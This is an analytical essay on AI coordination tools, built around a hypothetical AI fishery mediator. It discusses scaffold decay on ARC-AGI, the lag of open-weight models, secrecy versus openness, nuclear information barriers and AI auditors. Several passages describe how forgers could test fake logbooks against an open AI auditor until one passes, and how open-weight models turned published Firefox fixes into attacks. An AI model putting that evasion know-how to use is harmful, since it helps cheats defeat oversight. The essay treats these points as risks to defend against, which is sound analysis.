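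In late 2025 ARC Prize (2025) verified a scaffold by a company called Poetiq that used a refinement loop, in which a model proposes answers, checks them and revises them. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which nearly matched that score without Poetiq's scaffold, reaching 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, about a sixteenth of the cost.

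Johan Land, an independent researcher, then built a more elaborate system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 together make up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts the models read the grids as text, in some they read them as pictures, and in some they write a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose two answers. On hard puzzles, most attempts often share the same mistake, so a simple vote would pick the wrong answer.

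Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025. On 3 February 2026 the foundation announced its score of 72.9%, 18.7 points ahead of the best single model. By 12 February Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had a verified score of 84.6%.

Land's lead was longer than the nine days, since he had finished his system two months before Google overtook it. Deep Think is also a reasoning mode that probably uses a lot of computing, and an earlier preview had cost $77 per puzzle. It may do internally some of what Land's scaffold did from outside the model. Land published his code, but keeping it secret would not have preserved his lead, because Google's score of 84.6% was higher than his 72.9%, whether or not anyone at Google had read the code.

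Land could put the same scaffold around newer models. He expected this to raise the score further, but also to narrow the gap between his system and its best single model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on 17 November, which leaves at most 4.2 points for any scaffold to add. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September, matching the score Land's system had reached seven months earlier with three of the best closed models.

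This may exaggerate how quickly scaffolds usually lose their value. All the major AI companies were reporting ARC scores, and ARC Prize suspected that models had learned from the public puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours without being told them. No AI company is known to be competing to build the best model for mackerel quotas, so the mediator's scaffold might last longer than Land's.

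### Which scaffolds last longer?

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning work, a stronger model with a basic scaffold tended to close the gap that a specialised scaffold had opened with a weaker model. The paper offers a hypothesis for later work: newer models may need less help from a scaffold because *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools, may already fit them to their future tasks.

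The opposite may happen on long tasks. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), on short problems extra structure mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, but on changes to a large body of software, planning, checking and tracking progress let a strong model finish work it could not have finished alone. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that instructions written specifically for ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles, still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of summer 2026. A quota negotiation that runs for weeks looks more like the long tasks.

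Providers can also build a scaffold's functions into their own products. ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that general improvements would move "behind the API", meaning that customers would get them along with the model. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly with the test's official scaffold, and that no leading model using it got past the first level of one game. With one setting that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and another that compresses long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of that game.

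Any customer who had written their own good memory code lost some of their advantage that day, since competitors could now get a similar effect by changing two settings. ARC Prize expected the best results on particular tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and ways of checking answers. For the mediator, this suggests that general code for summarising old messages will lose its value quickly, while rules for checking a landing report against a vessel's track will stay valuable for longer.

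### Forethought's doubts about its own advice

Forethought recommends building coordination tools early but takes seriously the possibility that the effort would be wasted. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several reasons why a head start might disappear.

Companies might already have taken the best opportunities. Even where they haven't, if a foundation pays for a mediator, a company that would have built one may do something else, and a few years later the world has about as many mediators as it would have had anyway. Automation might also make the work cheap enough for anyone to repeat later. Land built his solver alone within months, with AI helping on both the code and the design, and such projects will probably get easier.

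Finally, the technology a specialised system is built on may change. Forethought mentions older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. A tool can stop working with new models, or it can still work but no longer be needed.

Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose neglected applications. They can also choose work that is slow to automate because it needs human participation. An early tool may even attract investment by demonstrating demand, in which case the market adds to the effort instead of cancelling it.

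The reply about timing matters most for coordination uses. Forethought argues that a scaffold is worth building even if the next generation of models will make it obsolete, provided the improvement comes at a critical time or helps to produce something lasting, such as good data. The mediator's first scaffold might be obsolete by Christmas, but if it settles the mackerel quota in October, the five states will still have their agreement.

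For work meant to last, Forethought prefers curating good datasets to improving scaffolds for particular models, because datasets depend less on how current models work. The evidence supports this more clearly for evaluation data than for curated corpora. A company with good test cases can search for a new scaffold each time the model changes, but competitors can often find substitutes for a curated corpus. Forethought also recommends aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and this can conflict with its preference for datasets. For example, a team with three months before a negotiation may do better to write a scaffold than to start a dataset that will take two years to finish.

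### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A competitor that rents the same base model as the mediator's company gets the latest model on the same day. People the providers refuse to serve depend on open-weight models, so the delay before those models match the best closed ones matters mostly for harmful uses.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put open-weight models about three months behind the leading models on average. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows longer lags on some later and narrower measurements.

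The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main source on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

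| Source | Test | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag also depends on the exact task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but trailed both at exploiting them.

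The difference in ability can also be large when the lag is only a few months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and a new open model matching it. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index when the best closed model had reached 60, yet a closed model had first scored 51 only 3.4 months earlier.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. In October, DeepSeek's latest model scored 5.8%, about three months after GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, but by then GPT-6 was already close to 100%. Epoch AI's index is a milder case. Epoch reports that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap represents about seven months of typical progress rather than four.

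### How fast might the mediator's lead shrink?

No one has measured how quickly the parts of a mediator lose their value, but an invented example shows what matters most. Suppose the company's mediator finds a settlement that all sides accept in 80% of talks, and its best competitor's does so in 60%. Of the 20-percentage-point advantage, 12 points come from the scaffold, 5 from the curated corpus and 3 from the evaluation data.

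Suppose each contribution has a half-life, meaning the time in which half of it disappears, of 3 months for the scaffold, 18 for the corpus and 12 for the evaluation data. After *t* months the advantage is

*A*(*t*) = 12 × 2^(−*t*/3) + 5 × 2^(−*t*/18) + 3 × 2^(−*t*/12).

The specialised system's advantage is about 9.1 points after 6 months, 5.4 after 12 and 2.8 after 24. The scaffold provides most of this advantage at first, but after just over two months it contributes less than the corpus and evaluation data together. After a year it contributes less than one point.

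All three half-lives are assumptions, so it is worth changing them.

| Assumption | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Scaffold: 1 month | 6.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Scaffold: 6 months | 12.1 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Corpus: 9 months | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Corpus: 36 months | 9.6 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| All three halved | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| All three doubled | 13.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 |

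The scaffold's half-life matters a great deal in the first year but hardly at all by the end of the second, when the corpus matters most. Which parts to invest in therefore depends on whether someone is planning for next autumn or the autumn after that.

Each half-life combines losses from copying with losses from better models. If copying alone would halve a contribution every *c* months and better models alone every *b* months, and both keep removing a constant share of what is left, the combined half-life *h* satisfies

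1/*h* = 1/*c* + 1/*b*.

Suppose the scaffold's three-month half-life comes from *c* = 12 and *b* = 4. Perfect secrecy would then lengthen it only to four months, and after a year 1.5 of the 12 points would remain instead of 0.75. For the corpus, suppose that *c* and *b* are both 36. Secrecy would double its half-life, and after a year 4.0 of the 5 points would remain instead of 3.1. If these guesses are roughly right, a company gains more in the long run by guarding its corpus than its scaffold, even though the scaffold is worth more on the first day.

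A scaffold's value can survive one model release intact and vanish with the next, so the smooth curve is misleading for a single company. A half-life of three months is better understood as about a one-in-five chance each month that a new model or a good copy eliminates the advantage. The formula gives the average over many such companies, while any one of them may keep the full 12 points for a year or lose them in a week.

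The formula also assumes that the company stops working on its mediator. Searching for a new scaffold after each model release might win back some of the lost points, though probably fewer each time.

### Uptake multiplies quality

A mediator's score doesn't measure how many people use it. If there are 100 fishery negotiations a year and the company's mediator takes part in 10 of them with a score of 80, it produces 8 accepted settlements. A competitor with a score of 60 that takes part in 40 produces 24. The number of settlements is the product of quality and uptake. The company would gain far more by doubling its uptake, which would produce 16 settlements, than by improving its scaffold, since even a perfect score would produce only 10.

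Users also tend to adopt a specialised system after it has lost much of its quality advantage. If the company takes two years to reach 40 negotiations, its remaining lead of 2.8 points would produce about one extra settlement a year. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had only one case three months after its launch. A scaffold with a three-month half-life would have lost half its value by then. Established users might still stay with the company because switching is expensive, so it can stay ahead in use after losing its lead in quality.

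### When a better model helps both sides

The lead of beneficial uses over harmful ones works differently from one provider's lead over another, because the same new model can help a mediator check logbooks and help a skipper forge them. The side that already has everything else it needs benefits first.

Browser security is an example of this. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this to both more capable models and much better methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla also had engineers who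 knew the code and the ability to send a fix to every user.

(The number of bugs says little about how dangerous they were, and the company may also have worked harder on them that month.)

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively," but attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic warns that its models can turn such fixes into working attacks, which endangers anyone who has not yet installed the update. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, for about $1,000 per release. By then attackers no longer needed the restricted model, and users' safety depended much more on how fast updates reached them.

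AISI treats the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. This gives defenders a lead over harmful uses only if they do prepare, and the lag may end abruptly. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers may have to wait for a capability, but they can then use it more cheaply than the defenders did.

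The same reasoning applies to the mackerel fishery. Suppose a base model good enough to check logbooks reliably arrives in *M* months, and the ministries have their data links, legal authority and trained staff in *R* months. The new checks can begin at the later of these two dates. Forgers get an equally good open-weight model ℓ months after the closed one and need another *d* months to make use of it. The lead over harmful uses is then

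(*M* + ℓ + *d*) − max(*M*, *R*).

In this example, *M* = 6, ℓ = 4 and *d* = 1, and the ministries need 12 months to prepare. A negative lead means the forgers are first.

| Situation | Checks begin | Forgeries begin | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries start preparing when the model arrives | month 18 | month 11 | −7 months |
| Ministries start today | month 12 | month 11 | −1 month |
| Ministries are already prepared | month 6 | month 11 | 5 months |
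| As above, and a scaffold makes an earlier model good enough in month 3 | month 3 | month 11 | 8 months |
| Ministries start today, but the model arrives in month 3 | month 12 | month 8 | −4 months |

In this example, starting to prepare now instead of waiting for the model gains six months, more than any scaffold could. The scaffold gains three months, but only if the ministries are ready. The checks can then start in month 3, and that gain remains even though the new model makes the scaffold obsolete in month 6. These numbers illustrate Forethought's argument about order.

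Faster general progress leaves unprepared ministries worse off, as the last row shows, because it helps the forgers immediately, while the treaty clause still takes just as long. Building the mediator should not bring the dangerous models closer. Forethought considers negotiation tools peripheral to general AI progress, unlike tools that automate research, which might speed it up.

The four-month lag is the most doubtful assumption. A provider can often recognise and refuse a request to break into a network, but a request to fill in a plausible logbook looks like ordinary paperwork. If forgers can rent the newest model, ℓ is zero and they are ready in month 7. Ministries that start preparing today are then five months late, and those already prepared have a lead of one month, or four months with the scaffold.

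## Does holding parts back help or harm tools meant for coordination?

The quota mediator's company has a reason to keep its checks secret from forgers, but honest skippers have a reason to want them open. Suppose the mediator reports that an Icelandic boat landed forty tonnes more than its logbook shows. The owner will ask how the system arrived at that figure, and so will the ministry in Reykjavik before it fines anyone. Neither is likely to accept the answer that the method is confidential but the company, which Norway also pays, considers it reliable.

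An AI mediator is useful only if parties on every side can use it and will accept what it produces. The secrecy that protects a company's lead over other providers can therefore reduce the number of agreements its mediator makes possible. Most specialised systems don't have this problem. A law firm, for example, can keep its contract-reviewing AI to itself and get the full benefit, because the other side never has to trust it.

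### What exclusion costs a network

Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so thirty states form 435 pairs, any of which may one day need a mediator. If a provider admits only ten of the states, a third of the total, its mediator can serve just 45 pairs, or about 10%.

| States admitted | Pairs the mediator can serve | Share of all 435 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10% |
| 15 | 105 | 24% |
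| 20 | 190 | 44% |
| 25 | 300 | 69% |
| 30 | 435 | 100% |

The share of pairs is roughly the square of the share of states. The share falls even faster for agreements among three states, since ten states form only 120 of the 4,060 possible groups of three, or 3%.

Competing closed systems have a similar effect even when every state has a mediator. If three providers serve ten states each and their systems can't work together, they cover 135 of the 435 possible pairs, or 31%. In the other 300 pairs, the two states use different mediators. The providers could reach those pairs by publishing a common format and procedure for joint cases, without revealing their prompts.

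Some pairs matter more than others, and ten states with large fleets might have most of the disputes worth mediating. But counting pairs can understate the damage a single outsider does. If four mackerel states each cut their catch by 10,000 tonnes and the fifth, which has no access to the talks, catches 40,000 tonnes more, the stock gains nothing.

A company normally wants more customers, so it would rarely exclude a state just to keep its methods private. A state is more likely to lack access because another client pays for exclusivity, because it is too poor to afford the fee, or because the developer of the base model doesn't serve that country. A state may also decline to use the tool because it can't inspect it.

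### Equipment that both sides can examine

Arms-control researchers have worked on that last problem since about 1990. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead and presents a sealed container to foreign inspectors, who want to know whether the warhead is inside. They could find out by measuring the radiation coming through the container, but a full measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built. The proposed solution is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed.

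*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the host and the inspector must both trust this device, for opposite reasons. Certification assures the host that no hidden channel leaks the secret measurements, and authentication assures the inspector that no hidden switch lets the host choose the result. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser says that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design one that "always gives you a green light when you want it to." If the inspector builds the machine instead, the host has to worry about what it records.

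Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to develop an information barrier together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the result. Each country built a prototype from a joint design. A germanium detector measured gamma radiation, and an electronic unit showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red light if there was too little or none. The unit then deleted its data.

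The parts were ordinary commercial components in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, and then take that module apart to look for changes. Afterwards, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data. The only output was a coloured light, so the two governments considered joint design essential to trusting the result.

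Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt. Norway played the nuclear power, and Britain sent the inspectors. But the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment their host supplied, so the exercise left out one of the hardest steps.

In an exercise in Britain the following year, the inspection suffered because the host explained too little. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts, for security reasons, would not discuss how the weapon's container was made or hand over plans of the building. The inspectors therefore could not judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work, or rule out that the host could fool the detector. They left with an incomplete picture of the facility, even though the host was hiding only the secrets it was supposed to protect.

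The two countries then tested their device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The new version checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold, without showing the ratio. They wrote the software twice to learn which version was easier to authenticate, once in a high-level programming language and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions a processor carries out. They released the software and hardware designs, but in 2015 still called the device a research tool. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no system had satisfied both host and inspector.

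Kütt and Glaser blamed modern electronics, which are too complicated to check. Their own prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have mapped every one. The chip also dates from the 1970s, before anyone had planned these inspections, so it's hard to believe that someone hid a switch in it to sabotage them.

The Apple sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares them with a *template*, a record taken earlier from a genuine warhead. If *M*ᵢ is the count in range *i* and *T*ᵢ the template's count, the software calculates

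χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)²/*T*ᵢ.

A large χ² means that the object doesn't match. With a pass mark of 100, the prototype clearly separated 150 measurements of a valid test object from 150 of an invalid one. In practice, the two sides would have to negotiate the pass mark. The objects were small laboratory sources, so the test gives little evidence about warheads. The prototype is more useful here as an example of which parts need to stay secret. Kütt and Glaser published the circuits, the software and the formula, and a real inspection would only have to keep the template and the measurements secret.

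Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, go further and avoid digital data processing. Their proof of concept sends neutrons through the object and counts only those in a few chosen energy windows. It has only a few parts, each large enough to see, which is meant to make certification and authentication much easier.

### How much of this carries over to AI auditors?

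An AI auditor that compares a ministry's secret vessel tracks with its skippers' logbooks has to meet the same two requirements. Iceland must know that the auditor won't pass its tracks to Norway, and Norway must know that Iceland hasn't rigged the auditor to approve everything. As with warheads, it helps to design the system jointly, keep its output very short and delete the data.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement much like an information barrier. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and what may go in and come out. In the paper's simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Each enters their wealth, and the system may answer only "first" or "second". The model must keep no memory of the exchange, and both sides must be able to check that the agreed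 model and prompt were used. Existing cryptographic methods can solve the millionaires' problem, but they can't yet handle a task like reading a thousand untidy logbooks.

The comparison with warhead inspection fails when the parties try to examine the model. An engineer can trace what 4,237 transistors do, but nobody can do this for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, even with access to all the weights. Iceland and Norway may be able to prove that the agreed model ran, but they would have to test it to learn whether it judges both fleets equally well. As Shumailov and colleagues admit, the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs.

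Openness also helps a cheat more when the inspector is an AI model than when it is a physical detector. A host who knows how a gamma detector works must still find something that emits the right radiation, but a skipper with a copy of the auditor can generate a thousand false logbooks, test them and submit one that passes. Shumailov and colleagues face the same dilemma, since the secure hardware available to them worked best with open models, but open models let adversaries prepare deceptive inputs in advance. To prevent this, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes hiding both the weights and the scoring rules from applicants for public money.

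A developer can sometimes keep a model hidden while outsiders check what code was run on it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Britain's AISI and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, put a model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can produce certificates of what it has run. The certificates showed that only test code approved by both Anthropic and AISI had run, and the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial used public questions and GPT-2, a tiny model that was already public, so it tested the procedure but not its security against a determined thief.

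The parties can also rely less on any one tool. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips, and recommended up to six largely independent layers of verification. Some layers use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, which both sides would vet. Others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade the technical layers until much more research was done, while whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

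The same idea would make an open auditor safer in the fishery. Suppose a skipper has practised against the auditor and can get a false logbook past it every time. If inspectors also check one landing in ten, chosen by lottery after he has filed the logbook, he has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of cheating on twelve landings without being inspected on any of them, even if the rules of the lottery are public.

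### The case for publishing everything

Secrecy makes it hard to answer a minister who suspects that the mediator favours Norway. If the company publishes the code, prompts and model version, the minister's own engineers can do the name-swapping test themselves. A state that can't afford the company's fee, or that the company refuses to serve, can run its own copy. And if the company goes bankrupt in September, the October talks can still take place.

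Publication also lets people outside the original group take part. Norway and the United Kingdom expected other countries to have more confidence in a verification process developed by many states than in one developed by two. Forethought recommends building arbitration tools transparently because parties won't accept binding decisions until they are confident the system is neutral.

Some historical evidence suggests that companies may develop a mediator even if they have to give it away. *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2017) examines three nineteenth-century cases in which inventors shared improvements with competitors. Firms using the new technologies kept earning high profits for a decade or more, and where inventors had patents, the patents brought in relatively little.

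Their explanation is that the old technology was still in use and kept prices up. Suppose there are 100 fishery negotiations a year, and a human mediator costs €100,000 for each. Providing AI mediation costs two companies €40,000 per negotiation, but each has enough trained staff for only ten a year. Human mediators must handle the other eighty, so the price stays near €100,000. Then one company cuts its cost to €30,000.

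| | Price | Inventor's profit if it keeps the secret | Inventor's profit if it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI handles 20 of the 100 negotiations | about €100,000 | €70,000 each | €70,000 each |
| AI can handle all 100 | €40,000 if secret, €30,000 if shared | €10,000 each | nothing |

While human mediators set the price, sharing costs the inventor nothing and may bring useful improvements in return. Once AI mediators can do all the work, competition lowers the price to the competitor's cost, and sharing eliminates the inventor's profit. Bessen and Nuvolari found that a shortage of people who could build and run new machines often delayed this stage. Software needs fewer such people, so the period when sharing is harmless to the inventor may be shorter than in the age of steam. But treaty clauses and trained civil servants are still scarce, which could keep human mediators employed for years.

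A company could also publish its software and charge for running it, as OpenAI does with Codex CLI, or rely on a community that others can't copy, as X does with Community Notes. The risk of misuse is a better argument against publishing everything.

### The case for restricting access

Five fish-processing companies that wanted to run a cartel could ask the mediator for almost exactly the same help as the five states trying to conserve a fish stock. Both groups want to divide a limited quantity, whether it is the fish stock or the market for fish fingers. Each member has a minimum it won't reveal to the others, and they all need to know afterwards whether anyone cheated.

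Cartels often fail because members secretly cut prices to win customers. The confidential monitoring that Forethought sketches would solve that problem for them. An AI auditor would read every member's invoices, report only whether anyone had undercut the agreed price, and delete the rest. Deleting the data would protect trade secrets when honest firms use such a tool, but in a cartel it would destroy the evidence a prosecutor needs.

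Whoever first suggests a coup risks arrest. A networking tool that reveals people's interests only when it finds a match could remove much of that risk. Forethought describes a trade-off that it doesn't claim to have solved. If people's wishes are widely visible, governments and companies can exploit them, and if those wishes are completely private, criminals can find each other.

A company can't recall a tool it has published, but if it runs the tool on its own servers, it can turn customers away. AI developers already restrict access to cyberattack capabilities this way. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests and that the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.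 Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Restricting access may give selected defenders a head start of about half a year, based on how far open-weight models have lagged recently. It also makes OpenAI responsible for deciding who counts as a defender.

The same policy would work less well for mediators. Requests to divide a market or produce a plausible logbook look like ordinary business. A provider would have to check who its customers are and whether they may lawfully make the agreement, as banks check the source of their customers' money. The processors could also avoid the provider by writing prompts for a general model. Restricting the scaffold might therefore delay a competent cartel by weeks but leave a small fishing state with no engineers without a mediator for years.

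Restriction makes more sense for capabilities that are harder to rebuild, such as a secure service where competitors can show their books to an AI auditor. The provider could require a sealed record that only a court can open. Lawful users would give up a little privacy, but a cartel would probably avoid the service.

Keeping secrets also slows the people who develop a tool. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) studied HP Labs, the research arm of the computer company Hewlett-Packard. Staff there complained more often about delay than about worse decisions or fewer ideas, the effects the study had expected from restricting communication. In one project, HP put identifying tags in each copy of the source code so it could trace a leak. Staff thought the tags worked, but adding them delayed the code and lengthened the project. In another, a partner abroad had to encrypt its messages while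 HP's auditing rules required plain text, which caused more delays and extra work.

The study is small, with five interviews at one site, and can't show how long such delays usually last. But it suggests a conflict between secrecy and lead time, the two methods that manufacturers in earlier surveys relied on most. If an AI scaffold's advantage halves every three months, as in the previous section's invented example, a scaffold whose release is delayed two months by secrecy rules would lose about 37% of its advantage before anyone benefited from it.

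### The case for open methods and guarded records

The states can disclose some parts of the mediator and hold back others. A delegation mostly needs to inspect the method, meaning the system's questions, its rules and the code that turns evidence into a verdict. Most of what a cheat or a competitor could misuse is in the records. The vintage information barrier is divided in the same way, with a public design and a secret template.

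HP's staff made a similar distinction. Every interviewee cared more about protecting clients' confidential information than the laboratory's technical knowledge, which the researchers had expected a leading laboratory to guard most closely. If client information leaked, HP could lose future contracts and sometimes face legal penalties. The mediator's company is in much the same position, since it could survive the publication of its prompts but probably not of the terms Iceland would have settled for.

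For the fishery, this policy might look as follows.

| Part | Who can see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for proposing a settlement | Everyone | Delegations can check for bias, and other fisheries can use them |
| Code that compares logbooks with vessel tracks | Everyone | An accused skipper can contest the result |
| Each delegation's minimum | The mediator, until the talks end | Other delegations would exploit it |
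| Raw vessel tracks and inspection files | The ministry that owns them and an agreed custodian | They show what inspectors overlook |
| Forged logbooks for testing | The custodian | A forger could practise on them |
| Boats chosen for inspection | Nobody, until they land | Advance notice would defeat the inspection |

The code for comparing logbooks is the hardest entry to decide. Forgers could practise against it if it were published, but an accused skipper can't answer the charge without seeing it. The states can publish the code and rely on random inspections to catch skippers who have learned to beat it. They could also keep it secret and let a court-appointed expert examine it, though other skippers would then have to trust the expert.

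Guarding the records requires a custodian, such as the institute that could hold the mediator's private tests. A custodian with every fleet's movements and every ministry's inspection files would be an attractive target for spies. The states could limit the damage from a breach by keeping each ministry's records on its own computers, running the agreed code there, and sharing only the verdict. But Iceland would then again control the computers where its records are checked, and Norway would need proof that the code ran on the real tracks. Secure enclaves may eventually provide part of that proof, but they can't show that a boat's tracking device was on the boat.

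For the mackerel states, this policy seems better than publishing or withholding everything, because it gives accused skippers an answer without giving forgers the inspection files. It does less to prevent cartels, since five fish processors could use the published rules for dividing a catch to divide a market.

### Unequal access and the case for speed

Forethought worries that some people will get coordination tools earlier than others, or get better ones. Small groups with a clear common interest already find it easier to organise than the public does. Forethought's example of a tool that could widen the gap is *charter tech*, AI that searches constitutions, treaties and company rules for weaknesses. If everyone has it, they can repair a loophole before anybody uses it, but a faction that alone has it can use the same search to plan a takeover.

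Publishing the software solves only part of this problem. Forethought points out that negotiation, arbitration and facilitation could use a lot of computing time, which favours the rich. Suppose each mackerel state sends its own AI delegate to the talks. All five can download the same code, but Norway may be able to pay for a hundred times as much preparation as the poorest state. The rules of the talks could set an equal computing budget for each state, but the others couldn't easily stop Norway from preparing at home.

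Despite these risks, Forethought favours developing some of the tools faster. It thinks AI developers and governments may need them to avoid a dangerous race with one another, and that society can use them to organise against cartels and coups. It also expects somebody to build them anyway, perhaps with less concern for misuse and for who gets access. People who start early can influence how the tools are used and who gets them.

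That last argument supports shaping the tools more strongly than speeding them up. Suppose a capable auditor will exist in twelve months. A cartel needs one month to adopt it and the competition authority needs twelve, so the cartel has an eleven-month head start. If a foundation pays to have the auditor ready in six months, both adopt it six months sooner and the head start is still eleven months. If the foundation instead helps the authority prepare, so that adoption takes three months, the head start shrinks to two months.

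This order of events is plausible, since Forethought itself expects businesses to adopt coordination tools before diplomats do. Forethought does not recommend accelerating every tool. It considers transparent facilitation one of the safer choices, because a cartel has little use for a facilitator whose work outsiders can see. Confidential monitoring is more dangerous, but it may also be what rival states need most, since they won't open their files to each other without it. Forethought regards whether the benefits outweigh the harms as an open question.
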